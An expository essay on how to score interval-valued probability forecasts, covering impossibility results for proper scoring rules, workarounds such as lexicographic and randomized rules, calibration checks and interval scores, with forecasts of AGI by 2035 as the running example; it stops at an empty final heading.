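The Brier score squares the distance between one probability and the outcome, so scoring an interval the same way requires choosing which of its probabilities to use. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) extends the score to lower and upper probabilities. The natural first attempt is to use the end of the interval closer to the outcome, so an interval from p to q scores (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² if it does not.

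Under this rule, the forecaster who gives AGI by the end of 2035 a probability of 10% to 40% scores 0.36 if it arrives and 0.01 if it does not. But he could improve both scores by widening his interval. If he reported 5% to 50%, he would score 0.25 or 0.0025. If he reported the vacuous interval, 0% to 100%, he would score a perfect 0 whatever happened.

The obvious repair is to charge for width by adding q − p to the score. The vacuous interval then scores 1 in both cases, but the charge is so heavy that no interval is worth reporting. An interval of 25% to 75% scores 9/16 whatever happens, while a point forecast of 50% scores 1/4. The forecaster with 10% to 40% has the same problem, because 25% would give him a better score in both cases:

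| Report | Favourable end: AGI / no AGI | With width added: AGI / no AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 0.36 / 0.01 | 0.66 / 0.31 |
| 0% to 100% | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| 25% to 75% | 0.0625 / 0.0625 | 0.5625 / 0.5625 |
| 25% | 0.5625 / 0.0625 | 0.5625 / 0.0625 |
| 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

In fact, the midpoint beats every interval under the second rule. Write w for the width. If the event happens, the midpoint scores

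(1 − q + w/2)² = (1 − q)² + w(1 − q + w/4),

while the interval scores (1 − q)² + w. The midpoint's score is lower because w/4 is always less than q, which makes the last bracket less than 1. The calculation for the other outcome is the same with p in place of 1 − q.

A smaller penalty for width doesn't work either. Suppose the rule adds only a fifth of the width to the score. The interval of 10% to 40% then scores 0.42 if the event happens and 0.07 if it doesn't, and no point forecast beats it in both cases. But a colleague who believes exactly 25% can now lower her expected score from 0.1875 to about 0.147 by pretending to be undecided and reporting 13% to 60%. The undecided forecaster can also gain by misreporting his bounds, since 12% to 39.7% scores 0.4190 or 0.0698, slightly better than his honest interval in both cases.

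No other fraction solves both problems. If the penalty is at least half the width, every interval scores worse than some point forecast, whether or not the event happens. If it is less than half, someone who believes exactly 50% gets a better expected score by reporting an interval around 50%.

### Why no other formula works

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for intervals. A rule is continuous if a small enough change in the bounds makes only a small change in the score. It is strictly proper if the honest report, which may now be an interval, is the only best one.

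An interval has two free endpoints, but a scoring rule can distinguish reports only by their scores if the event happens and if it doesn't. Suppose two different intervals get the same score if AGI arrives. Then one of them scores at least as well as the other in both outcomes, so a forecaster who believes the other interval loses nothing by reporting this one, whatever he thinks about AGI. A strictly proper rule must therefore give every interval a different score for the case where AGI arrives.

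A continuous rule can't give every interval a different score for the same outcome. If a forecast moves gradually from 10% to 40%, to 20% to 40%, to 20% to 50%, to 10% to 50%, and back to 10% to 40%, its score for AGI arriving changes without jumps and ends where it began. Any rise or fall in the score has to be reversed before the end of the loop, so at least two different intervals on the loop get the same score. Point forecasts avoid this problem because they lie on a line. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the Brier score for an event that happens falls from 1 to 0 and never takes the same value twice.

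There is another way to see the conflict, which applies whenever a rule gives point forecasts their ordinary Brier scores. Consider how such a rule might score 10% to 40%:

- It might treat the interval like 30% if AGI arrives (0.49) and like 20% if it does not (0.04). The interval then beats a point forecast of 25%, which scores 0.5625 or 0.0625, so someone who believes 25% should report the interval instead.
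- It might treat the interval like 20% if AGI arrives (0.64) and like 30% if it does not (0.09). Now 25% beats the interval, and the undecided forecaster should report 25%.
- It might treat the interval like the same point in both cases, for example 25%. The two reports then always have equal scores, and the forecaster has no incentive to choose the honest one.

Each forecast has a pair of possible scores, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. Point forecasts already cover all the useful pairs, so any interval must beat, lose to or tie with some point forecast. This argument doesn't require the scores of intervals to be continuous.

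### The assumptions

The theorem assumes that the scoring rule is continuous, and a strictly proper rule without that property would have a serious defect in practice. The loop in the proof can be as small as one likes and can start near any interval. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use this in *Scoring imprecise credences* to prove that a strictly proper rule would have to be discontinuous in every neighbourhood of intervals, however small. Few forecasters could say whether their lower bound is 10% or 10.1%, but under such a rule that difference could matter a great deal.

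The theorem also requires the score to be a single number that depends only on the report and the outcome. It still holds if scores can be infinite, for example for someone who gave 0% to an event that happened. A judge can get around the theorem by returning something other than a number, or by making the score also depend on chance or on information about how someone will use the forecast. The rules that work under added assumptions do this.

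The theorem assumes little about the forecaster, only that if he regards one report as acceptable, he also accepts any report that does at least as well in both outcomes. The original proof also assumed that people with exact probabilities maximise their expected score, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that this is unnecessary. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid the result by choosing a different decision rule such as Γ-maximin or E-admissibility, since both satisfy the weaker assumption.

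The result holds for any finite number of events, so the interviewer could not make honest intervals uniquely best by also asking about 2030 and 2045. The result also covers some alternatives to intervals, including Dempster–Shafer theory.

Singh and colleagues proved a related result under a stronger requirement. They call a rule proper only if the honest report does at least as well as every other report according to every distribution in the forecaster's credal set, that is, according to every member of the committee. They show that the only rules that meet this requirement give every forecast the same score, which makes them useless.

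This happens because of the vacuous interval, whose committee includes one member who is certain that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035 and another who is certain that it will not. For both to approve of an honest report, the vacuous interval must have the best score in each outcome. In the case of the forecaster with 10% to 40%, every committee member gives both outcomes some chance and must think the forecaster's honest interval at least as good as the vacuous one. Since no interval can score better than the vacuous one in either outcome, the forecaster's interval must have the same score in both. The same argument applies to a point forecast of 15%, or to any other forecast that leaves both outcomes possible.

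This result doesn't need continuity, but its requirement is hard to meet even in principle. A committee member who believes 10% and one who believes 40% will disagree about which report to send to a scorer. Singh and colleagues trace the impossibility to this indecision, which the forecaster cannot resolve alone. The theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues is more troubling because it requires the committee to agree only on rejecting a report that does worse in one outcome and no better in the other.

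### Can accuracy justify an imprecise belief?

De Finetti used scoring rules to get people to announce honest probabilities. The philosopher James Joyce instead takes the score to measure how far a belief is from the truth, even if nobody announces the belief or is penalized for it. He tries to derive the rules of rational belief from the aim of accuracy. He also thinks that when evidence is unspecific, a rational person's belief should usually be an interval.

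Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that Joyce cannot keep both commitments as he formulated them. Under strict immodesty, a principle Joyce accepts, a rational person should find only her own belief rational on grounds of accuracy. This principle is the counterpart of a strictly proper scoring rule, so the theorem applies to it.

Joyce responds by denying that a single number can measure the inaccuracy of an interval. Perhaps an indeterminate belief lies an indeterminate distance from the truth. The forecaster who gave 10% to 40% would then have a range of Brier scores, from 0.36 to 0.81 if AGI arrives and from 0.01 to 0.16 if it does not.

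Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that the same reasoning would also rule out single-number accuracy scores for people with exact beliefs. Their example is a man who is confident that it often rains in Seattle, which is true, and that Munich is in northern Germany, which is false. His overall accuracy depends on how much weight each topic gets, and they think the weights depend on someone's interests. If Joyce lets interests settle the weights, he can give intervals single-number scores too. If he gives up numerical scores altogether, he loses much of the existing case for the probability axioms, and making that case was the purpose of his programme.

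Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strict immodesty instead. If one person believes that the chance of rain is 90% and another believes 90.1%, strict immodesty requires each to consider the other's belief irrational, which seems excessive. Joyce defends it by pointing out that a belief undermines itself if it implies that some other belief would be more accurate. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that this shows only that a person's belief should be among the best by her own estimate, not that it must be the only best one. An experimenter needs a unique best report because otherwise people could misreport without penalty, but a person forming a belief doesn't have that problem.

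The weaker principle allows intervals to be scored, but their width hardly affects the score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add three conditions. A belief must score better if all its probabilities are closer to the truth, adding worse probabilities to a belief must not improve its score, and adding better ones must not harm it. They prove that every interval must then score the same as some single probability between its bounds. If that probability is the midpoint, 10% to 40% scores the same as 25%, and the vacuous interval scores the same as 50%.

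This does not worry Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, because they think the width of an interval should reflect evidence rather than accuracy. They compare a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops with someone who assumes that all 19th-century presidents did. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but the historian has much better evidence. Similarly, someone who has studied AI for years and someone who has just heard of it might have equally accurate beliefs about AGI by 2035, even if only the first has grounds for a narrow interval.

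Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, draws the stronger conclusion that accuracy can never require anyone to hold an interval. Her proof resembles the three cases above. For any interval on a yes-or-no question, some exact probability is equally accurate if the answer is yes. It must also be equally accurate if the answer is no, because otherwise one of the two beliefs would be as accurate as the other on a yes and less accurate on a no, and she assumes that this cannot happen to a coherent belief. So every interval has an exact probability that is equally accurate whichever answer is true.

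She also argues that it is hard to justify even permitting intervals on grounds of accuracy alone. But she concludes that if rationality sometimes permits or requires imprecise beliefs, then there is more to rationality than accuracy. A defender of intervals can therefore accept the whole proof and reject the idea that accuracy is all that matters, much as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler do.

### Do more questions change the result?

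Berger and Das's *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision* identifies two gaps in Schoenfield's argument. First, her proof covers a person with opinions about only two possibilities, and real people have opinions about more. The forecaster might also consider whether AI progress will be slow or fast, which gives four possibilities, AGI or no AGI under each. A point forecast that matches his accuracy in one of these might do better in a second and worse in a third. Second, even if the interval and the point are equally accurate, the interval isn't thereby irrational, because both might be permissible as far as accuracy is concerned.

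But Berger and Das then close the gaps and make a stronger case against imprecise belief. Their main added assumption is that the accuracy of someone's whole set of beliefs depends only on the accuracy of each belief. This lets them match each interval with a point separately, which guarantees a tie in accuracy for any number of possibilities.

To show that an interval may at best tie with a point, they describe a four-sided die and a five-sided die of completely unknown bias. A person who knows nothing else gives every side of both dice a probability of 0% to 100%. The accuracy of this interval must match that of some point, and since the interval is the same every time, the point must be the same too. For the probabilities to add up to 100%, the point must be 25% for the four-sided die and 20% for the five-sided die. It can't be both, so the matching points are incoherent for at least one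 die, and Joyce's own results imply that some coherent set of probabilities is more accurate.

With the Brier score, for example, suppose the vacuous interval scores the same as a forecast of 25%. Giving that interval to each of the five sides then scores a total of 0.75² + 4 × 0.25² = 0.8125, whichever side comes up. Giving each side 20% would always score 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80, which is better because lower Brier scores are more accurate. The same would happen to a forecaster who gave the vacuous interval to each of five periods in which AGI might arrive. Berger and Das point out that this also undermines Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's position, because evidence can't break a tie between an interval and a point if the interval is less accurate.

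The argument is strong against anyone who measures accuracy with numbers and accepts the assumption about separate beliefs. It is weaker against Joyce's idea of a range of scores. Berger and Das show that some ties remain even without numbers, but they assume that any two belief states can be compared in accuracy, which they admit is more questionable. A range of scores need not satisfy that assumption. If AGI arrives, the interval of 10% to 40% scores from 0.36 to 0.81, and the point forecast of 25% scores 0.5625, which lies inside that range. Someone could reasonably say that neither forecast is more accurate and that they aren't equally accurate either. On that view, though, many forecasts can't be ranked.

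Another reply to Schoenfield is that she considers an artificially narrow set of claims, which leaves out frequencies, and that exact beliefs can turn out less accurate than intervals once frequencies count. Someone who gives exactly 50% to heads on every toss of a coin of unknown bias should presumably also expect about half of the tosses to land heads. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, that expectation is badly wrong, while someone with a vacuous interval never committed to a frequency.

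The reply works best against a person who treats the coin as fair. She would give about a 96% chance to between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses. But another person with exact beliefs could treat every bias as equally likely. He would also give each toss a 50% chance of heads, but he would think every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely, so he isn't committed to a frequency near one half. Anyone who makes the reply also needs an answer to Berger and Das, whose result covers any number of possibilities. The arrival of AGI by the end of 2035 is also a single event, so frequencies apply only if someone groups its forecast with others.

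Because of ties, standard approaches based on accuracy allow a person to move back and forth between an exact and an imprecise belief without learning anything, as Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield note in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. They propose a different account, also based on accuracy, in which a person may move arbitrarily from an imprecise belief to an exact one but never the other way. On this account, the forecaster who holds 10% to 40% could rationally settle on 15% when pressed for a number. But if he started at exactly 15%, he could not rationally move to 10% to 40% just because the number made him uncomfortable.

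Philosophers who look to accuracy also differ in how they measure it. According to *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, accuracy can be a reason to hold imprecise beliefs, but only under some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule. That makes it hard to use accuracy as a neutral test between intervals and points, because the choice of measure and rule affects the result.

### What scorers can still do with intervals

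The impossibility theorem concerns incentives, so it doesn't show that an interval is an irrational belief. That conclusion also requires assuming that accuracy is the only aim of belief and that a single number measures it. A forecaster who thinks his evidence about AGI rules out 5% and 50% but favours no number between 10% and 40% over the others can reject either assumption without making a mathematical mistake.

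The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from evaluating intervals. If forecasters have no prize to win and report honestly for other reasons, a scorer can compare their bounds with how often events happen over many questions. She can also ask each forecaster for a single number and apply the ordinary Brier score. Schervish and colleagues show that the E-admissible answers are then exactly the probabilities in the forecaster's credal set. A single answer of 15% won't reveal the bounds, but designers of other scoring methods can build on this result.

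The organiser of a forecasting tournament should therefore ask which false reports a proposed scoring rule would reward. A midpoint score, for example, does not depend on an interval's width, so contestants can report any width they like. That may be acceptable if the organiser only wants to rank people by the centre of their intervals, but she can't use the scores to tell who was honest about being undecided.

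## Scoring methods that work under added assumptions

A scorer can give an undecided forecaster a reason to report honest bounds if she adds assumptions to those of the impossibility theorem, either about how the forecaster makes decisions or about how someone else will use the forecast.

### Scoring each bound separately

A forecaster who follows Γ-maximin picks the report with the best worst-case expected score. Even if the scorer knows he does this, the ordinary Brier score won't reveal his bounds. Schervish and colleagues show that he reports the probability in his interval closest to 50%. A forecaster whose interval is 10% to 40% therefore reports 40%, and so does one whose interval is 39% to 40%.

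Under the Brier score, a cautious forecaster is drawn towards 50% because that forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. This safe forecast can differ under other strictly proper rules, and it is about 58% in an example from Schervish and colleagues. A cautious forecaster with an interval of 20% to 70% would therefore report 50% under the Brier score and about 58% under their rule.

Seidenfeld and colleagues use two modified Brier scores that in effect move the safe forecast to 0% and to 100%. For a reported lower bound r, the loss is (1 − r)² if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and 1 + r² if it does not. This is the Brier score with an extra loss of 1 when AGI fails to arrive. A committee member who believes p expects a loss of

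p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)(1 + r²) = 1 − 2pr + r².

This loss falls as p rises, so the worst case always comes from the member with the lowest probability. For the forecaster with 10% to 40%, that member believes 10% and expects

1 − 0.2r + r² = 0.99 + (r − 0.1)².

The forecaster therefore minimises his worst expected loss by reporting exactly 10%.

For a reported upper bound s, the extra loss of 1 applies if AGI arrives. The total loss is then 1 + (1 − s)², compared with s² if AGI does not arrive, so a member who believes p expects a loss of 2p(1 − s) + s². This rises with p, so the worst case is the member with the highest belief, 40%, who expects 0.64 + (s − 0.4)². The best report is therefore 40%, which minimizes this worst-case loss.

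Each score works if the forecaster considers it alone. If he cares about the total of the two, he should misreport:

| Report | Total expected by the 10% member | Total expected by the 40% member |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 1.27 | 1.57 |
| 40% to 40% | 1.36 | 1.48 |

The worst case for the honest report is 1.57, but for a report of 40% to 40% it is only 1.48. The total has a single worst case, which here comes from the member at 40%, and reporting a lower bound of 10% has no benefit under that member.

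Changing the weights doesn't help, because the best report still has equal bounds. It is 20% to 20% if the upper-bound score counts a quarter as much as the lower-bound score, and 10% to 10% if it counts a hundredth as much. For any fixed weights, the report with the best worst case is also the best report for a forecaster who holds some single probability in the interval, and that forecaster would set both bounds equal to that probability.

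Seidenfeld and colleagues fix the method by keeping the two scores separate instead of adding them. The forecaster compares reports by the lower-bound score and uses the upper-bound score only to break ties. A report with a lower bound other than 10% loses the first comparison, whatever its upper bound. Reports with a lower bound of 10% tie, and the one with an upper bound of 40% wins the tie-break. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, calls this a lexicographic rule because it orders reports the way a dictionary orders words. The rule is strictly proper for the bounds of a single event, and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the score is an ordered pair, not a single number.

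An ordered pair of scores cannot be paid out as money. The tie-break requires that no gain on the upper-bound score, however large, can make up for even the slightest loss on the lower-bound score. If the scorer pays a prize for each score, the forecaster will again care about the total. Points on a leaderboard have a similar problem. A contestant never ties with others who gave different lower bounds, so if he only wants to finish ahead of them, he can report any upper bound.

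The method also depends heavily on the forecaster using Γ-maximin. Under E-admissibility, he may act on any probability in his interval. If he acts on 25%, he would report 25% for both bounds, and the scorer could not distinguish him from a forecaster who believed exactly 25%.

### Drawing the weights at random

Singh and colleagues avoid the theorem by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a client pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of whatever she gains by acting on his report. If she announces that she will use the midpoint of his interval, he has no reason to lie about the midpoint, but he gains nothing by being honest about the width, since an interval of 20% to 30% would earn him the same as 10% to 40%.

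So the client announces how likely she is to use each possible weighting of the two bounds, collects the interval, and only then draws a weighting at random. She acts on 10% if all the weight falls on the lower bound, and on 20% if a third of it falls on the upper bound.

In the simplest case, the client's loss is the Brier score and every weighting is equally likely. She then acts on a probability drawn uniformly from the reported interval, and the average score is the midpoint's score plus the variance of the draw, which is w²/12 for an interval of width w. For 10% to 40%, the variance is 0.0075.

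| Report | Average score if AGI arrives | Average score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 0.5700 | 0.0700 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |

The honest interval has a loss 0.0075 higher than the point forecast's in either outcome, so every committee member would rather report 25%. Yet Singh and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind is strictly proper.

The proof relies on an unusual definition of the forecaster's expected score. For each possible draw, he uses the drawn weighting to collapse his own belief to a single probability, then calculates his expected score as if he believed that probability. He uses 10% if the client draws the weighting that picks out 10%, and 40% if she draws the one that picks out 40%. Then he averages over the draws. If he reports his interval honestly, the client always gets the same probability he is using for that draw, and his average expected score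 is 0.1800. Reporting 25% gives 0.1875, because it differs from that probability on nearly every draw. Honesty is now better by 0.0075, the same amount by which it was worse before.

A forecaster who cares about his pay will find the definition hard to accept. The client's draw has nothing to do with AI, so it should not affect how likely he thinks AGI is. If he keeps one probability fixed when averaging over the draws, he does better with 25%, whatever that probability is. Averaging this way also turns the method into an ordinary continuous rule with one number for each outcome, so the impossibility theorem applies again. The randomness therefore helps only under the assumption about how he evaluates each draw.

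Singh and colleagues motivate the assumption by noting that the forecaster cannot rank some reports on his own, and that the client's weighting lets him do so. An adviser might accept the client's weighting for that reason, much as an accountant values a company cautiously for one client and optimistically for another. But an adviser that conscientious would probably give his honest bounds if the client asked for them.

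The assumption is more plausible for intervals that come from conflicting data. Suppose a computer model gives a 50% chance of rain from one weather station's records and 70% from another's. For each drawn weighting, an engineer could test the model on records mixed in those proportions, so that the weighting determines both the test data and the forecast, as the definition requires. There are no such records to mix for AGI by the end of 2035.

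The method also requires that different intervals lead the client to different best actions, which Singh and colleagues treat as a "fingerprint" of the interval. Suppose the client is the company that should prepare for AGI if its probability is above 20%. Whether the forecaster reports 10% to 40% or 5% to 50%, she prepares whenever more than a third of the weight falls on the upper bound. The two intervals earn him the same share on every draw, so he has no reason to choose the honest one. A client choosing between two options therefore can't use this method unless she adds an artificial payment such as the Brier score.

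### Trading off two kinds of error

Konek drops the requirement that honest reporting be the only best policy. He looks at which bets a forecaster is willing to accept and penalizes two kinds of mistake. A type 1 error is accepting a bet that loses money, and a type 2 error is failing to accept one that would have made money. A report's inaccuracy is the total penalty for both, with larger penalties for larger losses and larger missed gains.

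The tickets that pay $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 give a simplified version. Suppose someone offers to sell the forecaster a ticket at every price from 0 to $1, and to buy one from him at every price. With an interval of 10% to 40%, he buys at 10 cents or less and sells at 40 cents or more. If AGI arrives, his sales were type 1 errors, and his refusals to buy at more than 10 cents were type 2 errors. Over all prices, he loses 0.18 on the sales and misses gains of 0.405 by not buying, a total of 0.585. If AGI does not arrive, the total is 0.085.

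Under equal penalties, a point forecast gets exactly its Brier score, so 25% scores 0.5625 or 0.0625 and beats the interval in both outcomes. But the comparison reverses if losing a dollar counts for enough more than missing a dollar:

| Report | Equal penalties: AGI / no AGI | Losses count 2.45 times: AGI / no AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 0.585 / 0.085 | 0.846 / 0.092 |
| 25% | 0.563 / 0.063 | 0.970 / 0.108 |

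With the heavier penalty for losses, no other report beats 10% to 40% in both outcomes. Konek hopes to find a rule with this property for each coherent imprecise belief, so that no alternative is certain to be more accurate.

The drawback is that the rule no longer distinguishes indecision from caution. Under the same penalties, someone who believes the probability is exactly 25% gets her best expected score by reporting about 12% to 45%. She accepts fewer bets because losses are penalized heavily, so she reports an interval even though she is not undecided. The rule also suits only one degree of width. It makes 10% to 40% a sensible report, but a forecaster whose honest interval is 10% to 60% could improve his score by narrowing it, whether or not the event happens. The scorer would have to know roughly how undecided he was before choosing the penalties.

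Konek's general theory is unfinished. For three possible outcomes, he can take any belief of a broad type and construct penalties under which no other belief scores better in every outcome. Whether these penalties also expose all incoherent beliefs depends on two conjectures that he has not proved, and he calls the construction "lamentably baroque". There may be no simpler one. Konek's (2023) poster on the project includes Van Camp's result that if penalties satisfy an extra condition called super-additivity, the penalty for a bet depends only on what the bet pays in the actual outcome. Such penalties work only for a narrow class of beliefs.

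Konek has a good practical reason to want rules of this kind despite their flaws. Engineers who train neural networks to give imprecise classifications need a score that changes smoothly, so that they can calculate which small adjustment would improve it, and the tie-breaking rule doesn't provide one. He also argues that some misreporting is useful. An expert who is too afraid of false judgements may hold a needlessly wide interval, and a rule that encourages her to report a narrower one could give a decision-maker information they need. Conversely, public health officials might want experts to report as if they feared false judgements more than they do.

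That defence works for a decision-maker who knows which way she has pushed the experts, but not for a reader who sees a published forecast of "10% to 40%" and wants to know what the forecaster believes. Singh and colleagues add that an earlier family of Konek's rules, based on the Hurwicz rule, is covered by their negative result, so it cannot be strictly proper for intervals either.

### Scoring the decision, and checking calibration

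Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, think nobody can evaluate an imprecise forecast "in the void". They score it by the actual loss to someone who uses it to choose an action by Γ-maximin.

The company that faces a loss of 100 units will prepare if the report is 10% to 40%, and that report scores 20 whether or not AGI arrives. A report of exactly 40% leads to the same decision and the same score. So if the forecaster knows the user's losses, a single well-chosen probability may serve as well as an interval.

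Fröhlich and Williamson find that imprecision may become necessary when the forecaster doesn't know the user's losses. Suppose a second company can spend 20 units on an investment that returns 100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035. Given the interval, it considers the worst case of 10% and declines, but it would invest if given a forecast of 40%. Only the interval leads both companies to the choice that Γ-maximin recommends for someone who believes the probability is between 10% and 40%.

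Their account also needs a model of how outcomes arise. The one they favour resembles a long series of coin tosses in which the bias varies from toss to toss within some range. The forecaster then aims for the best average score under the least favourable probability in that range. This makes sense for a computer that classifies thousands of cases from several groups. AGI would be a single toss, so the range of biases would have to come from the forecaster's opinion, and the score would no longer be based on data.

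Calibration is a separate test of a forecast. A point forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 15% of the events to which he gives a 15% probability happen. The obvious extension to intervals is that between 10% and 40% of the events to which he gives 10% to 40% should happen. For point forecasts, the honest probability gets the best expected score and is also calibrated, but Fröhlich and Williamson show that the best-scoring imprecise forecast need not be calibrated.

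This might happen with the Brier score, for example. If the true chances of a series of events vary between 10% and 40%, the single forecast with the best worst-case score is 40%. But if most of the chances are near 10%, far fewer than 40% of the events will happen, so a forecaster who reports 40% will look badly calibrated, while one who reports the range 10% to 40% will pass.

The test is easy to pass, though. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 40% to each of 40 independent events. If every true chance were 40%, there would be about a 4% probability that 22 or more of them happened. If every true chance were 10%, there would be about a 1.5% probability that none did. So a scorer would have reasonably strong evidence against the forecaster's bounds only if none of the events happened or at least 22 did.

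He could also pass dishonestly by giving the vacuous interval, which is always calibrated. Or he could take 30 events that he knows won't happen and 10 that he knows will, and give them all 10% to 40%. The overall frequency would be 25%, the middle of the interval, so his calibration would look excellent. A scorer can catch this by sorting the events by topic or difficulty and checking each group, though each group will have fewer events. A calibration check is therefore most useful when forecasters have no incentive to cheat and the scorer wants to find honest mistakes.

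### A proper score for date intervals

The difficulties so far do not affect date intervals, such as "an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2031 and 2060". For these, scorers have a good rule, which the statistician Robert Winkler studied in the 1970s and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery later popularised as the interval score. If the interval runs from l to u, should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, and the outcome is x, then the score is

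(u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x is below l,

(u − l) + (2/α)(x − u) if x is above u,

and just the width, u − l, if x falls inside. Lower scores are better. An 80% interval has α = 0.2, so each year by which it misses costs 10 points:

| AGI arrives in | Score for 2031 to 2060 |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 29 + 10 × 2 = 49 |
| 2040 | 29 |
| 2070 | 29 + 10 × 10 = 129 |

Because of the multiplier, a forecaster expects the best score when he reports the 80% interval he believes. Suppose he considers starting his interval one year later. This removes one penalty point for width whatever happens, but adds 10 points if AGI arrives before the interval starts. The expected gain and loss are equal when he gives such an early arrival a probability of 10%, so his best interval starts there. By the same reasoning, it ends where he gives a later arrival a probability of 10%, which leaves 80% of his probability inside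 the interval.

The scorer also needs a rule for the case where AGI never arrives, because the formula gives no finite penalty for it. She could treat any arrival after 2100, or no arrival, as an arrival in 2100. The interval of 2031 to 2060 would then receive a penalty of 429 points if AGI didn't arrive this century. A forecaster who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance would minimize his expected penalty by ending his interval at 2100.

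Konek describes a large-scale use of this score during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Delphi group in the United States ran a forecasting hub to which modelling teams submitted intervals for cases, hospitalisations and deaths. The group scored intervals at several levels of α and averaged the results. By November 2021 it was building its combined forecast from the ten models with the best scores over the previous twelve weeks, giving more weight to those with better scores.

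Konek treats those submissions as imprecise forecasts, but a team could derive all of them from one exact distribution over case numbers, as a forecaster can with a date interval. The interval score encourages teams to report two points of that distribution.

The score does not work for bounds on a probability, because nobody observes the probability. The scorer would have to use 1 for x if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and 0 if it does not. With α = 0.2, a report of 10% to 40% would score 0.3 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.3 if AGI arrives and 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.3 if it does not. The vacuous interval, 0% to 100%, would score 1 in both cases. Anyone whose probability was between 10% and 90% would get the best expected score by reporting the vacuous interval, so a forecaster who believed exactly 15% would look completely ignorant.

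### Near-term questions as a test

The COVID-19 modellers could learn from new outcomes every week, but someone forecasting AGI by the end of 2035 has only one outcome to wait for, and his reward may be worth less to him by then. Schervish and colleagues note that even the Brier score gives forecasters a reason to misreport if it is paid in a currency whose value depends on the event. If a dollar is worth half as much in a world with AGI, a forecaster who believes 15% and pays his Brier score as a penalty in dollars does best to report about 8%.

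A scorer can avoid waiting for AGI by asking questions about AI that will resolve within a year or two. These could ask about the best score on a published benchmark or about AI task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Both measures are related to progress towards AGI, and neither requires a panel to decide what AGI means.

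Forecasters can give intervals for task length and receive interval scores. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 10 to 40 hours for the end of 2027, and the outcome is 60 hours. In hours, his score is the interval's width plus ten times the miss, or 30 + 10 × 20 = 230. But if task length grows by doubling, measuring in doublings is better because it keeps a few very high outcomes from dominating everyone's record. His interval is then two doublings wide and misses by about 0.58 of a doubling, for a score of 7.8. Either scale rewards honesty, because changing the units doesn't change which value he thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding.

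For a question such as whether any system will score above 80% on some benchmark by next December, the scorer can ask for a single probability and use the Brier score. She can also record bounds and check their calibration once enough questions have resolved. She should fix in advance which version of the benchmark counts, who runs the test, what help the system may have, and how the question resolves if the maintainers withdraw the benchmark.

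The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament shows what readers can learn from such a record. Both its experts and its superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, so a reader in 2025 had reason to suspect that their longer-range forecasts were also too slow. But the reader could not tell from the record how much too slow they were. Nor was the record a reason to prefer the experts' dates for advanced AI to the superforecasters' much later ones, because the two groups had scored about equally.

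How far a near-term record bears on a long-range interval depends on why the interval is wide. Suppose the forecaster with 10% to 40% has three committee members, and he asks each about ten independent near-term milestones:

| Committee member's view | Chance of each milestone | AGI by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 20% | 10% |
| AI progress is fast | 70% | 40% |
| Benchmarks rise fast, but automating jobs is slow | 70% | 10% |

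If nine of the ten milestones happen, the slow-progress member of the credal set will have predicted very badly. It gave each milestone a 20% chance, which made the probability of nine or more about 4 in a million, compared with about 15% at 70% each. Updating by Bayes' rule never removes a member from a credal set, but the forecaster could reasonably decide to drop this one. His lower bound would still be 10%, because the member that separates benchmarks from jobs gives 10% and predicted the milestones just as well as the member at 40%.

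To raise or lower that bound, the scorer needs questions on which those two members disagree. She might ask what share of customer-service firms will have replaced most of their staff by 2028, or how many accounts an AI will close without human help. Questions about task length and benchmark scores resolve quickly and clearly, but they mostly test views about AI capability. If the forecaster's interval is wide because he doesn't know how capability will turn into completed office work, even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores won't narrow it.

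The ten milestones would rarely be independent, either. One new training method could bring several forward together, and a shortage of chips could delay them all. A scorer with fifty questions about the next two years may have evidence about only a few separate developments. Questions spread over several years would give her evidence about more of them.

### Which method to use

None of these methods is best for every purpose, and in several cases the scorer would do better not to score the bounds at all.

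| Purpose | What to ask for | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank forecasters in a tournament | One probability for each near-term question | Brier score |
| Find out what an adviser believes about AGI | Both bounds, and one probability | No prize for the bounds; check their calibration on other questions |
| Learn how someone follows a worst-case rule in an experiment | One bound at a time, from separate groups | One-sided Brier scores |
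| Make one known decision repeatedly | A forecast suited to that decision | The losses of the person who acts on it |
| Train a program to give imprecise outputs | Sets of probabilities | Konek's penalties, with the weights stated |
| Forecast when AGI will arrive | A date interval with a stated probability | Interval score, with a rule for "never" |

A tournament organiser who wants to include the forecaster whose interval is 10% to 40% could score his answer of 15% and publish the bounds beside it without a score. He would then gain nothing by widening or narrowing them. To reward him for the bounds as well, she has to be confident about how he makes decisions, because the randomized rule and the one-sided scores both fail if she is wrong.

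## How to judge whether an interval's width is honest

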